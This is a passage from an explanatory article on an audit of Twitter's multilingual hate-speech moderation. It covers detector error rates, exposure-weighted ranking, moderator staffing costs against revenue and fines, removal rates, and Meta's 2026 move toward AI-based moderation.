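With the Lithuanian error rates and a prevalence of 0.29 percent, the classifier would flag 0.81 × 0.0029 / 0.0122, or about 19 percent of all posts. HateDay calculates that moderators would have to read at least 10 percent of tweets, which in English would be 5.1 million a day, to catch more than 80 percent of the hate. Reading the same share of Turkish tweets would catch only about 40 percent. Results were better in NaijaHate, where reading the top 1 percent, or about 10,000 tweets a day, would catch up to 60 percent.

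In the audit, Tonneau and colleagues tried to reduce how much hate people see rather than how much exists. They ranked each tweet by its hate score multiplied by log(1 + e), where e is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. A tweet with a hate score of 0.5 and 20 such interactions gets 0.5 × log(21) = 1.52, so it ranks above one with a score of 0.9 and two interactions, which gets 0.99. This saves a lot of reading because two-thirds of hateful tweets had no interactions in their first ten minutes, while 11 percent received 80 percent of the total.

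This ranking always gives a tweet with no interactions a score of zero, but a threat sent directly to its victim can do harm even if nobody else likes or shares it.

The simulation assumes that each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. Three moderators check each tweet, so this works out to about 267 decisions a day per moderator. The team used the number of moderators per language that the company reported to the European Union in 2023, and assumed that 31 percent of them handled hate speech.

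With this staff, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure to hate across the six languages for which the company reported figures. It reported none for Indonesian or Turkish. The reduction would have been meaningful in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained almost unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators would be enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many.

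The table shows what reaching 80 percent would cost per year under different assumptions. The percentages in the table are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators, all eight languages | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 1.3% | $20.7 million | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
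| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 8.2% | $13.6 million | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 2.7% | $4.5 million | 5.5% |

The team compared these costs with the largest fines regulators can impose. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of global turnover. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in force at the time of the tweets, allowed up to 50 million euros. Preventing 80 percent of exposure to hate speech in English or German would cost far less than either maximum.

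### Money or detectors?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits, and Twitter's record supports this. About 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted, and those with explicit threats of violence were no more likely to be gone than the others. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, while hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones. Removal rates for hate speech did not differ significantly between languages, so Twitter apparently did little even where detectors worked better.

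The conclusion is less convincing for Arabic and Turkish. Arabic has about nine times as many tweets as German, which explains part of its greater need for moderators. But English has about four times as many tweets as Arabic and needs far fewer moderators. At the wages the team assumed, 1.3 percent of revenue would pay for roughly 1,100 English-language moderators. After a similar calculation for French and German, about nine in ten of the 21,665 moderators remain for Arabic, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, although these five languages together have fewer tweets than English. The team attributes the high total mainly to Arabic and Turkish, where detection is hardest.

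Low wages keep the total down. The team started from $20 an hour for English and adjusted it for local prices, which gives $15.15 for German and $4.53 for Arabic (using prices in Egypt). If every moderator earned $20 an hour, the total would be about $1.27 billion a year, or a quarter of Twitter's revenue. The total also excludes management, training and infrastructure. Other assumptions may make it too high, since three reviewers per tweet is generous and a platform's own detectors may be better than the public ones.

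A platform can partly make up for a weak Arabic detector by hiring thousands more moderators, or it can improve the detector and hire fewer. It has less financial reason to do either in Arabic than in German, because the British and European fines do not apply to content in most Arabic-speaking countries.

### Fewer human moderators

Platforms have recently automated more of their moderation. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would rely more on AI to enforce its rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the company had long paid outside firms such as Accenture for human review and had begun testing tools built on large language models. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the change would take place over the next few years.

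In a statement quoted by the trade publication Social Media Today, Meta said it would deploy the new systems "once we've seen them consistently perform better than our current methods". It said that people would still guide moderation, and that AI was better suited to tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and scams whose operators keep changing tactics.

The effect on small languages depends on how Meta makes that comparison. English and Spanish posts could dominate an overall average, so the new systems might do better in total while making more mistakes in Amharic or Burmese. To find out, Meta would have to test each language separately on random posts labelled by native speakers.

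Automation could still help where a platform employs hardly any moderators for a language, especially if it only alerts reviewers or limits how widely a post spreads. A language model that recognises even a third of the hate speech in that language may catch more than the current staff. Automatic removal is riskier, and the audit team warns that moderation without human review leaves more hate speech online and removes more legitimate speech. A platform that dismisses its few Tigrinya-speaking moderators also loses the people who could notice that the detector is deleting harmless posts.
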